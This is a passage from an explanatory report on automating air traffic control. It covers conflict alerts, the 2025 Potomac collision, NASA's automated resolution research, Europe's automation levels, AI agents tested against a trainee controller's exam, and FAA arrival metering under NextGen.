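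This is reassuring about ordinary traffic, where controllers usually find the conflict themselves. It is weaker evidence about the rare case where the controller hasn't noticed anything and the alert is the last chance, since a sample of a few hundred alerts may contain hardly any such cases. Accident investigators start from those cases. In 2006 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, asked the FAA to redesign its conflict and low-altitude alerts after eleven investigations in which controllers had missed an alert or failed to act properly on it. An earlier investigation had found that somebody had muffled a low-altitude alarm's speaker with paper and masking tape.

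Newer studies found higher rates of false alerts, though in different airspace. Tang replayed full days of recorded traffic from two American approach control facilities and found that 85 percent of conflict alerts were false. A NASA prototype that also used planned routes and altitudes avoided those false alerts. In a separate test on simulated traffic, 8 percent of its loss-of-separation warnings were false. The prototype would require controllers to type in some altitudes that they now give only by voice.

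*The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (Diack, Blundell and Li, 2024) reports an expert review of 315 alerts from eleven months of operation in West African upper airspace. All but two were false, partly because the system had not properly aligned the positions from its different sensors. Of 26 controllers who answered a survey, 73 percent said that false alerts increased their workload, and 38 percent said that false alerts reduced their awareness of the traffic. The survey results are controllers' own impressions, and a system with over 99 percent false alerts is an extreme case.

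### The collision near Reagan National

On the night of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. The controller's conflict alert worked, unlike in the 2002 collision over Überlingen, where the visual alert was out of service. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) provides the timeline.

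| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 117 | The controller tells the helicopter about the jet. The helicopter crew reports it in sight and asks to keep clear of it visually. The controller approves. |
| 26 | The conflict alert begins. |
| 20 | The controller asks the helicopter whether it has the jet in sight. |
| 17 | The controller tells the helicopter to pass behind the jet. Somebody in the helicopter presses a microphone switch and blocks most of the message. |
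| 15 | The helicopter crew says that it has an aircraft in sight and asks again for visual separation. The controller approves. |

The controller was finishing an exchange with another helicopter when the conflict alert began, and he spoke to the Army crew six seconds later. But he never gave either crew a safety alert, the standard urgent warning with the other aircraft's position and, where possible, an instruction to turn, climb or descend. He gave the jet's crew no warning about the helicopter. The Board concluded that a safety alert to either crew could have allowed that crew to avoid the collision.

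Allendoerfer and colleagues cite research showing that a radio exchange about a manoeuvre takes about eleven seconds on average and that an aircraft set up for landing needs another ten to twelve to start climbing. That leaves the controller about four of the 26 seconds to notice the alert, understand it and choose what to do. The controller was also handling both aeroplanes and helicopters, on separate frequencies, and had felt "a little overwhelmed" ten to fifteen minutes earlier.

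The alert gave the controller little help in judging the danger. Three calculations can trigger it: one projects the aircraft's tracks forward in straight lines, one looks for aircraft manoeuvring towards each other, and one checks how close they already are. All three produce the same flashing letters and sound. Alerts were common at Reagan National. In the half hour before the collision, the sound is audible behind 18 of the controller's transmissions. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Wilson, 2026), the investigators' presentation on controller performance, lists desensitisation as a concern.

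Nuisance alerts are common when pilots are keeping clear of each other visually, because the software cannot detect that a pilot has agreed to do so. In this case the helicopter crew had agreed, but was probably looking at the wrong aircraft. The alert was correct but looked just like those nuisance alerts, which may be why the controller asked whether the crew could see the jet instead of ordering a turn.

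The Board mainly blamed a helicopter route that ran too close to a runway approach and the air traffic system's heavy reliance on visual separation. It also found that a system with more authority could have helped. The jet's TCAS announced "Traffic, traffic" but gave no instruction, because it doesn't give instructions at such low altitudes. In the Board's simulations, a newer version that could give them at lower altitudes cut the risk of collision by more than 90 percent. This result supports giving machines authority in the last seconds before a possible collision, when a controller has almost no time to act, but it is little evidence for or against giving them authority ten minutes earlier.

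The Board also recommended that the FAA change the conflict alert to show how severe a conflict is, and then train controllers to use it. An FAA manager testified that available software improvements could give the three kinds of alert different colours or sounds. In 2007, more than eighteen years before the Board's report, Allendoerfer and colleagues had recommended alerts with several levels of urgency. The change would have left every decision with the controller, so reluctance to give a machine authority doesn't explain the delay.

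## Experiments with automated conflict resolution, and Europe's automation levels

Beyond alerts and probes, researchers have built software that works out how to resolve a conflict, and in some designs the software also sends the resolution to the aircraft. In a 1998 study, the National Research Council argued in detail against letting software send resolutions to aircraft, focusing mostly on what happens when automation fails.

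### The 1998 panel's rule

The panel recommended letting the computer choose the action for tasks with low uncertainty and risk. Where uncertainty and risk are higher, it recommended that the computer do no more than suggest a preferred action, which is level 4 on the ten-level scale. A design could exceed that level only if it kept controllers vigilant, aware of the traffic, practised in manual control and working as a team, and allowed them to recover from a failure.

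The panel also wanted controllers to carry out a suggestion themselves, by voice or by hand, particularly when the computer offers only one. A controller who has to speak a clearance is more likely to review it first.

The panel reasoned that automation lets more aircraft into the same airspace, often on less regular routes, which makes the traffic harder for controllers to keep in mind. Their manual skills also fade when the computer does the work, although the panel admitted that nobody knew how quickly this happens in air traffic control. A controller who is out of practice and has a weaker picture of the traffic will take longer to respond if the computer fails. There is also less time to respond when aircraft fly closer together. Automation can therefore shrink the margin between the time available and the time the controller needs, on which safety depends.

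The panel warned policymakers that a safety model built on median response times can lead to very different conclusions from one built on the slowest. Suppose, for illustration, that a failure leaves 60 seconds before two aircraft lose separation. The design looks safe if the median controller needs 40 seconds to recover, even though a controller who needs 90 seconds will be too late.

The panel's last recommendation on recovery was that it should not depend on skills that are likely to fade. This rules out the obvious backup plan of having controllers take over by hand, unless they keep practising the work that the computer normally does.

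### What people miss when the automation fails

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested part of this reasoning on experienced controllers. They simulated "free flight", in which pilots choose their own routes, and gave the controllers an aid that pointed out conflicts in advance. When the aid was reliable, controllers performed better and their mental workload fell. In a second experiment, the aid failed to point out a conflict, and controllers were more likely to miss it than when they worked without the aid. Eye-tracking showed that the controllers who missed it had looked at the radar display less, which may explain why they missed it.

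*Less automation better for controllers* (Wood, 2009) describes an experiment by Arathi Sethumadhavan, a psychologist at Texas Tech University. She trained 72 people on a simple air traffic simulator and divided them into four groups with different levels of automation. The first group had only colour-coded altitudes to help them. The software highlighted possible collisions for the second group, also recommended how to avoid them for the third, and resolved them automatically for the fourth.

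Sethumadhavan froze the simulation at random moments and asked the participants to reconstruct the screen from memory, including each aircraft's position, altitude, heading and destination. The group with colour-coded altitudes did far better than the other three. When the automation failed, participants with more automation were less able to detect collisions. She expected one failure to make them more careful, so she ran another scenario in which it failed again. The groups with more automation were still less aware of the traffic and slower to notice.

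These experiments support the panel's worry about awareness, but they don't support drawing the line at whether software has the authority to decide. Metzger and Parasuraman's aid only detected conflicts. In Sethumadhavan's memory test, people remembered the traffic much worse with every level of automation above colour-coding, even when the software only highlighted collisions and left every decision to them. An advisory tool can therefore make the person who is supposed to check it less able to do so.

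Sethumadhavan's results apply only partly to real control rooms. Her subjects had learned the task for the experiment, so they didn't have years of practice to draw on. They also had little skill to lose, so the study can't show how much skill controllers would lose over years of automated work. Working controllers often have a colleague beside them, and they have TCAS as a backup. But Metzger and Parasuraman found a similar effect in experienced controllers, so inexperience can't be the whole explanation.

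Laboratory studies may understate the problem. Participants see a failure within a few hours and may half expect one, while a controller could work with good software for years before it missed anything. The 1998 panel wanted research on this difficulty, including how to extrapolate from simulations in which people know something improbable could happen.

### NASA's Advanced Airspace Concept

At NASA's Ames Research Center, Heinz Erzberger took the opposite approach to the panel's. In his Advanced Airspace Concept, a ground computer resolves conflicts and sends the new trajectories to aircraft by data link, without a controller's approval. The concept is based on the view that controllers' workload limits how many aircraft a sector can hold, so the airspace could take more traffic if controllers no longer had to find and approve each resolution.

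Erzberger, in *Automated Conflict Resolution for Air Traffic Control*, sets out the algorithm at the centre of the concept. Like the method planned for AERA, it works by trial and error:

1. A conflict detector identifies two aircraft that will lose separation. It supplies their flight plans, positions, altitudes and speeds, the time left before separation is lost, and any later conflicts involving either aircraft.
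2. The algorithm matches the conflict to one of twelve types, eight of which involve an arriving aircraft. It then ranks the possible manoeuvres, and which aircraft should make each one. It generally prefers small deviations and short delays, or the manoeuvre that a controller would normally choose.
3. It sketches the first manoeuvre on the list, including the point where the aircraft rejoins its original route.
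4. A more detailed program turns the sketch into a full trajectory, using the winds and the performance of that type of aircraft. If the aircraft can't fly it, perhaps because the new altitude is above its ceiling, the algorithm goes back to step 3 with the next manoeuvre.
5. The conflict detector checks the full trajectory against all other traffic. If the original conflict remains, or a new one appears, the algorithm again tries the next manoeuvre.
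6. Once a trajectory passes, the computer can send it. When the aircraft replies that it will comply, the computer updates its record of approved trajectories.

Suppose a departure is climbing towards the altitude of an aircraft in cruise. The algorithm might first try levelling off the departure below the other aircraft, find a third aircraft at that altitude, and then try a turn. It moves only one aircraft at a time and generally doesn't combine manoeuvres, such as a turn and a change of speed. Erzberger accepted that combinations can be more efficient, but left them out because they are more complicated to carry out.

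False alarms make conflict probes hard to act on, so the algorithm normally waits until 8 minutes before a predicted loss of separation, when predictions are accurate enough to justify moving an aircraft. The detector itself can look about 20 minutes ahead. The new trajectory must be free of conflicts for 12 minutes, or up to 20 minutes for aircraft converging on the same arrival point. If no manoeuvre works, the algorithm tries again about every two minutes. With one or two minutes left, it makes a final attempt, requiring only 5 minutes free of conflict. If that also fails, a separate program called TSAFE takes over.

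Erzberger tested the algorithm in a non-real-time simulation and reported that it could resolve conflicts efficiently at traffic levels well above those of the time. Jeffrey Homola's *Analysis of human and automated separation assurance at varying traffic levels* (2008) then compared the algorithm with human controllers, using three modes. In the manual mode, controllers worked out resolutions with a trial planning tool. In the interactive mode, they could also call on the algorithm and modify what it proposed. In the automatic mode, the algorithm resolved conflicts alone. Homola ran each mode at one, two and three times the traffic levels of the time.

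Automation made the traffic safer and more efficient, especially at higher traffic levels. It also reduced workload significantly, and controllers generally rated its resolutions acceptable. This is good evidence that the algorithm could do the routine work better than people once traffic was heavy enough.

NASA then made the simulations more realistic. *Automation for Separation Assurance, Weather Avoidance and Schedule Conformance* (Prevot, Mercer and colleagues, 2011) describes a 2010 simulation in which controllers worked with automation that also had to avoid storms and meet arrival schedules. Traffic throughput and efficiency were high, although the team found areas that needed improvement. *Analysis of Interactive Conflict Resolution Tool Usage in a Mixed Equipage Environment* (Homola, Morey and colleagues) examines how controllers used a resolution tool with differently equipped aircraft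 and traffic about 50 percent above normal. *A Closer Look at Automation Behavior During a Human-in-the-Loop Simulation* (Mercer, Gomez and colleagues) covers a two-week simulation in 2012 in which controllers ran five neighbouring high-altitude sectors under four divisions of work between people and software.

Homola's results and the panel's reasoning can both be right because they concern different situations. Homola measured how well each mode resolved conflicts, how much delay it caused and how hard the controllers worked, while the panel worried about the minutes after the automation stops. Manual control could hardly be the backup at triple the traffic, because the case for the concept was that controllers could not handle so many aircraft. TSAFE is a backup for conflicts the main algorithm can't resolve, but it would not by itself cover the loss of the data link that carries the resolutions.

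The case for automatic resolution also depended on traffic growth. Homola cited forecasts that US air traffic would triple by 2025, but traffic grew far less than that and never forced the FAA to decide whether to adopt automatic resolution. At ordinary traffic levels, which controllers can handle, the benefits he found were smaller and the risks of a new system were harder to justify.

### Europe's five levels

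Europe has set dates for giving automation authority. SESAR, the European programme for modernising air traffic management, uses its own scale of five levels, which covers gathering and analysing information as well as choosing and carrying out actions. The SESAR JU's *European ATM Master Plan* (2025) gives the definitions and the target dates. (The SESAR Joint Undertaking, or SESAR JU, is the public-private partnership that runs the research.)

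| Level | What the computer does | What the controller does | Target date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, low automation | Gathers and analyses information | Makes and carries out all decisions | 2030 |
| 1, decision support | Offers several options or a range of workable ones | Chooses and carries out the action | No separate date |
| 2, resolution support | Proposes the best solution and carries it out after validation | Validates the solution or substitutes another | 2035 |
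| 3, conditional automation | Chooses the solution and carries it out | Supervises and can override | No separate date |
| 4, confined automation | Decides and acts silently within a predefined scope | Supervises when the computer reaches the edge of that scope | 2045, for certain phases of flight |

The software moves from giving advice to having authority between levels 2 and 3, which corresponds to the border between levels 5 and 6 on the ten-level scale. The 2035 target is therefore still an advisory system, and the plan leaves the move to authority for the following decade. At level 3, the controller could choose which aircraft the software guides and keep the rest.

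European control rooms in 2025 were a long way from level 2. Software for gathering and analysing information was widespread, but controllers got only limited help from tools that detect and resolve conflicts. They gave most clearances by voice. En route controllers could send simple clearances by data link, but pilots couldn't load them directly into the aircraft's systems. Providers made little use of machine learning, and only for work that wasn't critical to safety, such as traffic flow prediction and some airport ground processes.

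The plan expects Europe to be at level 0 in 2030 and at level 2 in 2035. It calls only for "significant progress" by 2030 in developing the new systems for level 2 and above. Air navigation service providers would then have five years to finish, approve and install them across the continent. The American plan of the 1980s also set a date of 2000 for automatic clearances, so a published target is weak evidence that the change will happen.

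The European plan also conflicts with the 1998 panel's advice in several places. At level 2, the computer carries out the solution once the controller has validated it, while the panel wanted the controller to carry it out by hand or voice, to encourage a proper review. SESAR JU also expects airspace boundaries to change much more often, and controllers' qualifications to depend on operating the system instead of knowing particular sectors. The panel thought much of a controller's understanding of the traffic came from a sector's lasting features, so it wanted routes to stay fairly stable.

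The problem of recovery is most acute at Level 4, where the computer would handle traffic on its own and bring in the controller when a situation became too complex for it. The controller would then have to take on the hardest part of the job after being least involved in what led up to it. SESAR JU wants training that preserves controllers' skills, and monitoring to spot early signs that the system is deteriorating. Training might keep controllers able to solve such a problem, but it doesn't give them a current picture of the traffic. The software would have to alert them early enough for them to build one.

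### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

Until then, advisory tools can help only if controllers accept the advice. Erzberger tried to make his algorithm acceptable by modelling its resolutions on the instructions controllers normally give. Hilburn, Westin and Borst (2014), in *Will Controllers Accept a Machine That Thinks Like They Think?*, went further and matched the advice to each controller.

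Researchers recorded how sixteen controllers resolved a series of simulated conflicts. They later showed the controllers the same conflicts, disguised by rotating the traffic picture and changing the names. This time the simulator displayed a suggested resolution that appeared to come from an automated system. It was actually either a replay of the controller's own earlier solution or a different but workable one from a colleague.

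Controllers accepted their own solutions more often than their colleagues', agreed with them more and responded to them faster. But they still rejected their own solutions about a quarter of the time.

Controllers may have rejected their own earlier solutions because many conflicts have several good ones, and a controller may prefer a left turn one day and a change of altitude the next. Some may also have distrusted the advice because it came from a machine. Either way, the same qualified controller had previously thought the rejected solution good enough to use, so a high rejection rate is poor evidence that an advisory system gives bad advice.

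Personalised advice should make a new tool easier to accept, but if controllers reject a quarter of their own solutions, they will sometimes reject even advice that perfectly matches their style. Personalisation could also give two controllers who take turns at the same sector different advice about identical traffic, and the software might copy a controller's bad habits along with the good ones. Controllers could also find it easier to approve familiar-looking advice without much thought, which would raise the acceptance rate but make them a weaker check on the software.

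### AI agents take a trainee's exam

Researchers in Britain have recently studied whether software can meet the standard expected of a trainee controller. Project Bluebird is a partnership between NATS, the UK's main air navigation service provider, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. The partners have built a detailed computer model of UK airspace, known as a digital twin, in which AI agents can control simulated aircraft without human approval.

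In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) argue that much earlier research made little progress because it simplified the job to suit the technology. They instead adapted NATS's five-month basic course for new controllers, whose content follows UK regulations. The agents could practise on about 30 exercises and then took three hidden test exercises of 30 minutes each, set in a fictional sector called Medway. Instructors watched and wrote reports, which a certified assessor used to grade each skill.

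The team tested two agents. Hawk follows rules drawn from interviews with experts and from training materials. Falcon uses an optimisation algorithm that repeatedly adjusts planned routes and altitudes to find safe and efficient ones.

| Agent and test date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
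| Hawk, August 2025 | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Hawk improved a lot in seven months, after its developers changed it to identify conflicts earlier and to get aircraft to their agreed exit altitudes. It still failed the exam, because a trainee must pass in every skill.

The assessor failed both agents on safety even though neither had allowed aircraft to lose separation. NATS teaches controllers to *ensure* separation, which means giving clearances that will keep aircraft apart even if the controller issues no further instructions. For example, a controller might stop a climb 1,000 feet below another aircraft's altitude until the two have passed, instead of letting the climb continue because the computer predicts a gap. Letting it continue may work, but that depends on the prediction being right or on somebody stepping in if it is wrong. The assessor found one unsafe clearance by Hawk and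 six cases where it failed to ensure separation.

This standard fits the 1998 panel's concern about recovery. A controller who has to take over has more time if the agent always leaves aircraft on safe paths than if it relies on its next instruction to keep them safe. Scoring the agents only by losses of separation would have given both a perfect safety score.

The grades seem reasonably reliable. At least seven instructors independently marked each of 19 runs, some by human trainees and some by agents. Their agreement was moderate to good, at 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and they marked the agents about as consistently as they marked the trainees. But the exam was easier than the real job, because the agents sent instructions through software instead of talking to pilots, and the arrangements with neighbouring sectors were fixed in advance. An agent that passed would still have been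 at an early stage of training, well short of a licensed controller.

Neither Hawk nor Falcon is a machine-learning system, so their grades are not direct evidence of what learned agents can do. The project is also working on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (2026) comes from that work. Carvell and colleagues want to use the instructors' feedback to design better rewards. Better rewards matter because a learned agent could do very well on a crude measure of safety without learning to ensure separation.

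In an earlier trial, which Karp and Iannotta describe in the magazine *Aerospace America*, an agent handled recorded traffic between 20,000 and 30,000 feet over London while human controllers handled recorded traffic in the sector above. The controllers then commented on the agent's performance. The Turing Institute called the results "promising", but it was judging its own work, and the test had no formal grades.

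The project planned a harder test for 2026, in which an agent would receive live flight data and direct simulated copies of the real aircraft. Researchers could then compare its decisions with those of the controllers on duty. Data would flow only one way, so nothing the agent did could reach a pilot. NATS's *Award winning AI research for the future of UK airspace* (2026), published in March, reported two awards for the project but no results from such a trial. It described the work as developing tools to support controllers. The Turing Institute had told Karp and Iannotta that an autonomous controller "would rightly take a very long time to regulate", so the researchers planned to turn to more realistic uses after testing how far autonomy could go.

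## Arrival metering under NextGen

While automatic conflict resolution remained in simulators, the FAA was installing a less ambitious tool, Time-Based Flow Management (TBFM). TBFM calculates when each aircraft heading for a busy airport should cross certain points on the way, and controllers work out how to get it there on time. It became a central part of NextGen, the FAA's modernisation programme of the 2000s to 2020s, which aimed to manage flights by time as well as position. Many facilities used TBFM only occasionally, even though following a timetable requires much less trust than letting a computer choose headings.

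### From landing times to seconds of delay

Time-Based Flow Management (TBFM) predicts each aircraft's arrival time from its flight plan and the wind forecast. It then sequences the aircraft and adds delay only where two of them would otherwise be too close, according to the FAA's *Section 25. Time-Based Flow Management (TBFM)*. For example, if a runway can take one landing every 90 seconds, TBFM delays an aircraft only if it would otherwise land less than 90 seconds after the one ahead.

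| Aircraft | Predicted landing | Scheduled landing | Time to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12:00:00 | 12:00:00 | none |
| B | 12:00:30 | 12:01:30 | 60 seconds |
| C | 12:01:00 | 12:03:00 | 120 seconds |
| D | 12:05:00 | 12:05:00 | none |

D keeps its own time because the runway is free again from 12:04:30.

Approach control has little room to delay aircraft, so TBFM assigns most of C's two-minute delay to the en route centre. Suppose approach control can absorb 30 seconds, the last stretch of en route airspace 60, and the stretch before that the remaining 30. Without the delay, C would enter the last en route stretch at 11:26:00 and approach control's airspace at 11:46:00. TBFM schedules it to enter them at 11:26:30 and 11:47:30 instead.

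The controller sees the delay on a "delay countdown timer" next to the aircraft on the radar screen. In the last en route stretch, C's timer starts at about a minute and runs down as the aircraft loses time. In NASA's 2014 simulation for the *Arrival Metering Precision Study*, controllers' accuracy depended significantly on how finely the timer displayed the delay.

An aircraft that slows from 480 knots to 450 needs 120 nautical miles to lose one minute. Turning away from the route and back is quicker, but it takes the aircraft off its planned path. This is why the FAA extended metering beyond the centre nearest the airport. AIN's *FAA Deploys New Time Based Air Traffic Metering System* (2013) describes metering points as much as 400 nautical miles from the edge of approach control's airspace. The basic timer suggests no action, but a later addition suggests a speed that would get the aircraft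 to its metering point on time, which is level 4 on the ten-level scale.

### Miles-in-trail

The older method, miles-in-trail, keeps a fixed distance between successive aircraft in a stream. Suppose A, B and C come from the west and D from the south. To leave room for both streams, traffic managers might ask for 15 miles between aircraft in each, which is three minutes at 300 knots. B then lands at 12:03:00. C would land at 12:06:00, but approach control has to delay it until 12:06:30 so that it lands 90 seconds after D. The aircraft lose a total of eight minutes, compared with three under metering, and the gap between A and B is long enough for another landing.

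Miles-in-trail spacing wastes little capacity when both streams are full, because aircraft from one fill the gaps in the other. When traffic is uneven, some gaps go unused, since aircraft from the west stay 15 miles apart even if none are coming from the south.

Metering wastes capacity when the predictions are wrong. If aircraft B meets an unexpected headwind and arrives a minute late, at 12:02:30, its original slot goes unused. Aircraft C is now only 30 seconds behind, so the approach controller has to delay it until 12:04:00. A controller using miles-in-trail doesn't need a forecast, because the radar screen shows the distance between two aircraft.

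### Installed at every centre, used at some

The FAA deployed the Traffic Management Advisor, the first version of its arrival metering tool, at all 20 en route centres in the contiguous United States between 1996 and 2008, but using it was optional. Between 2010 and 2013, the FAA upgraded it to Time Based Flow Management (TBFM) under a $202 million contract with Lockheed Martin. The FAA expected the upgrade to cut airborne delays by 2 percent, according to Aviation Today's *FAA Deploys Next Generation Time Based Air Traffic System* (2013).

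A 2015 report by the Department of Transportation (DOT) Office of Inspector General, *FAA Has Not Effectively Deployed Controller Automation Tools*, put the cost of developing and deploying time-based tools at more than $675 million over more than 15 years. Auditors visited seven en route centres, seven approach controls and the national command centre, and found that use of the tools was "fragmented and inconsistent". Three of the facilities had a working system but nobody assigned to manage it. Most facilities used metering only at peak arrival times. In bad weather, staff either switched it off or ignored its times.

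The auditors gave no national rate of use, and the FAA had no metrics for tracking the tool's benefits. But the auditors chose facilities partly because the FAA was introducing new TBFM features there, so neglect of those sites is unlikely to explain the patchy use.

*4th TBO Industry Day* (2022), a September briefing to the industry by the FAA and the controllers' union NATCA, reported that metering far from the airport was working for Denver and for some Los Angeles arrivals. Las Vegas was next, with Philadelphia and Newark due in 2024. The FAA had also built a tool to check whether metering was replacing miles-in-trail at particular airports. Progress was slow, partly because of the pandemic. GAO's *Air Traffic Control Modernization* (2023) reported that TBFM staff could not travel to facilities from March 2020 to February 2022, and that the first planned enhancement was running 15 months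 late.

*NextGen Final Report 2025*, the FAA's closing account of the programme, lists TBFM as deployed at all 20 centres. That was already true in 2013, and deployment doesn't show how often the centres use it.

### Why facilities left it off

Controllers complained most directly about the timer, which could be erratic, and many were reluctant to rely on it. Some said they had to talk to pilots more when using it. Managers and automation staff at all seven centres also reported technical problems, and the FAA found them in its own 2014 review, so the complaints may not just reflect dislike of a new method.

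Some of the jumps came from people changing the schedule. If a traffic manager increases the landing interval in the example from 90 seconds to two minutes, C's delay rises from 120 seconds to 180, and D, which had none, must lose 60. A controller who has nearly finished slowing C has to start again, with less distance left. Controllers call this "rippling". They can also disturb the timer themselves when they turn an aircraft, the usual way to lose time quickly. A turn outside the path TBFM expects makes its prediction less accurate, which can make the remaining delay harder to read.

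Controllers at six of the seven centres said that metering increased their workload. A sector may feed several airports, so a controller could be spacing one stream of aircraft by time and another by distance. In 2012 and 2013, controllers filed at least 54 confidential safety reports about the system. In two of them, controllers said that switching from distance to time as traffic built up had made the work more complex, causing distraction and a loss of separation.

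Controllers who metered arrivals often did extra work that benefited others. A controller who delays a San Francisco arrival over Utah, for example, smooths the flow for controllers and airlines hundreds of miles away. Metering across centres therefore needs agreements about who does what, and managers at three of the seven centres said it wasn't working well, partly because the FAA had not set up such agreements. Oakland could not rely on the Los Angeles, Salt Lake City or Seattle centres to help with its arrivals, because the centres used different settings. It also struggled to adapt its own system to San Francisco, and had asked for technical help without getting a solution.

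The FAA had also gone more than 15 years without providing a national course for controllers on sequencing aircraft by time, so they learned by watching colleagues or taught themselves. In 2015 it was introducing a 90-minute online course for controllers and a seven-day course for traffic managers, which it did not expect to finish giving until December 2017.

The prediction errors would have been a problem even for a well-run agency. Most of the other problems came from neglect that the FAA knew about. Seven government and industry reports between 2009 and 2014 had already identified one or more of the same problems.

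### What raised use

Local preparation seems to have helped. Houston got extra support from the FAA's technical centre, MITRE and a contractor to fit TBFM to its airspace and to new routes with smoother descents. MITRE estimated that the whole redesign would save airlines $6.1 million a year in fuel, near the bottom of its earlier range of $5.8 million to $16.7 million. It also found that TBFM might be adding delay, but did not include the cost of that delay in its estimate. At Fort Lauderdale, an article reposted on FlightAware credits successful metering onto a single runway to three years of joint work by the FAA, the airport and airlines. Neither case separates the effect of the software from that of the local preparation.

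The FAA also made metering much less optional. Its current orders direct facilities to use TBFM in preference to miles-in-trail wherever feasible. A facility that can't use it must notify the national command centre, justify the decision and log it. The FAA's *Notice 7210.890 TBFM* directed facilities to put the schedule on the controller's main display, a more prominent position than the conflict probe's warnings had in 2012.

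The FAA's *Section 1. General*, part of the controllers' order, now requires controllers to meet metering times to within a minute. If the timer fluctuates too much, they may return to miles-in-trail spacing for the affected aircraft until it settles. Keeping aircraft apart and the sector's procedures intact takes priority over the schedule. The 2022 briefing counted an aircraft as compliant if it was within a minute and a half, a looser test than the order's.

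### Unused advice and withheld authority

Under these rules, the FAA requires staff to follow a computer's timetable but does not let the computer send clearances. The controller still decides whether to slow or turn an aircraft, and can miss the scheduled time if separation requires it. A traffic manager decides when metering starts and stops. TBFM is therefore still advisory, although the duty to comply is stronger than "advisory" suggests. The ten-level scale does not measure this duty because it covers only what the computer does.

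Low use of TBFM is poor evidence that controllers or the FAA were protecting human authority over separation, because metering barely affected that authority. Even if the union had had no objections and the regulator had accepted automatic clearances, the timer would still have jumped and neighbouring centres would still have had incompatible settings. AERA was planned to issue metering manoeuvres without controller approval. With predictions like TBFM's, it would have automatically changed aircraft's speeds each time the schedule rippled.

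When facilities switch off a tool in storms, they build up no record of how well it works in those conditions. This can delay a transfer of authority, since anyone deciding whether to let the tool act alone would want that record first. This gives some support to the view that automation's advisory role reflects a lag, though poor management contributed as much here as immature technology.

### The tool for terminal airspace

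TBFM's schedule originally helped controllers only as far as the edge of terminal airspace, roughly 60 miles from the airport. Inside that airspace, approach controllers had to merge aircraft by eye, some on straight approaches and others on curved, satellite-guided ones. Four of the seven approach control facilities the auditors visited reported that aircraft on the new routes bunched up as they neared the runway. Controllers then had to turn aircraft off the efficient routes to keep them apart. In Seattle, fewer than 1 percent of eligible arrivals flew the curved approaches.

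The FAA had already tried twice to provide a tool for this airspace. It introduced the passive Final Approach Spacing Tool in 1999 but never fully deployed it, because of technical problems and difficulty getting controllers to accept it. It dropped the Relative Position Indicator in 2013, after spending 11 years and $7.5 million on it, because it concluded that the tool didn't meet the needs of controllers at busy airports.

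The third attempt was Terminal Sequencing and Spacing (TSAS), which NASA developed to extend the schedule to the runway. According to FAA's *Terminal Sequencing and Spacing (TSAS)*, it needed en route centres to deliver aircraft within 30 seconds of schedule, rather than the 60 seconds allowed for ordinary metering. If two aircraft are due 90 seconds apart, and the first is a minute late and the second a minute early, they arrive in the wrong order. With a 30-second tolerance, they stay in order and at least 30 seconds apart.

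The FAA originally planned to install TSAS at nine major airports between 2018 and 2022, according to Aviation Week's *FAA To Deploy Terminal-Airspace Sequencing Tool From 2018*. By 2015 it had pushed the start back to 2019, citing uncertain budgets. MITRE had warned that the timetable left too little time for engineering and trials. The 2022 briefing listed TSAS in two regions and showed it as on hold in both. In March 2023 FAA officials told GAO that they had deferred it, with no new date.

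### Data link arrives

NextGen did better with data link, which automatic clearances would also need. Controllers use it to send pre-scripted messages to the cockpit, and the pilot doesn't have to read them back. The FAA planned to equip 55 towers by May 2019 and finished almost three years early. By July 2022, controllers at 65 towers could send departure clearances this way.

The en route centres took longer. The FAA planned to give all 20 a basic service by September 2021, but had reached only 12 by September 2023. All 20 had it by 2025, when 68 commercial operators and more than 8,000 aircraft were using it. The fuller service, with more complex messages such as holding instructions, was due at every centre by December 2023, but the FAA still listed it as unfinished in its final report, with work running to 2027.

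AERA's designers had to plan around aircraft without a data link. That obstacle is now largely gone for airliners at high altitude, but the FAA uses the link for messages that controllers send. This is slight evidence against the idea that authority passes to the computer once the equipment is in place. The evidence is still early, because the last centres got the basic service only recently and some aircraft still rely on voice.

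### What NextGen delivered

Congress launched NextGen in 2003, and the FAA was supposed to complete it by 2025. According to GAO, the FAA projected in 2018 that NextGen would cost at least $35 billion through 2030, with the FAA paying about $22 billion and industry about $13 billion. The FAA had spent over $15 billion by the end of 2024.

NextGen's forecast benefits were larger and less stable. Flying's *DOT's Inspector General Questions FAA's Assumptions on Next Gen* reports that the Inspector General called an early figure of $161 billion by 2030 "overly optimistic". AIN's *DOT Inspector General Report Faults FAA NextGen Progress* (2024) reports that the FAA later projected $100 billion by 2030, although it had already acknowledged that it couldn't achieve this in time. The FAA had also promised to have all major systems "in place by 2025", meaning that each would be in at least one location.

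The DOT Office of Inspector General found in *Observations and Lessons Learned From OIG Reviews* (2025) that NextGen had delivered about 16 percent of its total expected benefits by December 2024. Further gains depended partly on airlines buying equipment for their aircraft. According to AIN (2025), the FAA replied that NextGen would still return $36 billion to $63 billion by 2040. The FAA's final report suggests that efficiency benefits from 2008 to 2025 were probably worth tens of billions of dollars, but describes the estimate as illustrative and not an official finding. The 16 percent figure is the better guide to how far NextGen fell short of its promises, though if those promises were inflated, the programme may still have been worth its cost.

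NextGen gave controllers new en route computers, and aircraft now broadcast their satellite-derived positions about once a second. The FAA describes the automation as a way to help people handle more information and make better decisions, a much less radical aim than AERA's. The programme still suffered similar delays and overruns, so giving up on automatic clearances was not enough to make modernisation easy.

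Under a 2024 law, the FAA closed the NextGen office on 31 December 2025 and passed its work to a new office. By then the government had announced a replacement programme, the Brand New Air Traffic Control System. AIN (2026) reported that the programme would need about $31.5 billion through 2028.

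## Collision avoidance in the cockpit and the Überlingen accident

TCAS sends its instructions straight to pilots, without a controller's approval. Larger American airliners have had to carry it since the end of 1993, but for almost a decade the rules were unclear about what pilots should do if the controller gave the opposite instruction. On 1 July 2002 that confusion contributed to a collision over Überlingen, in southern Germany, which killed 71 people.

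### From a transponder reply to an instruction

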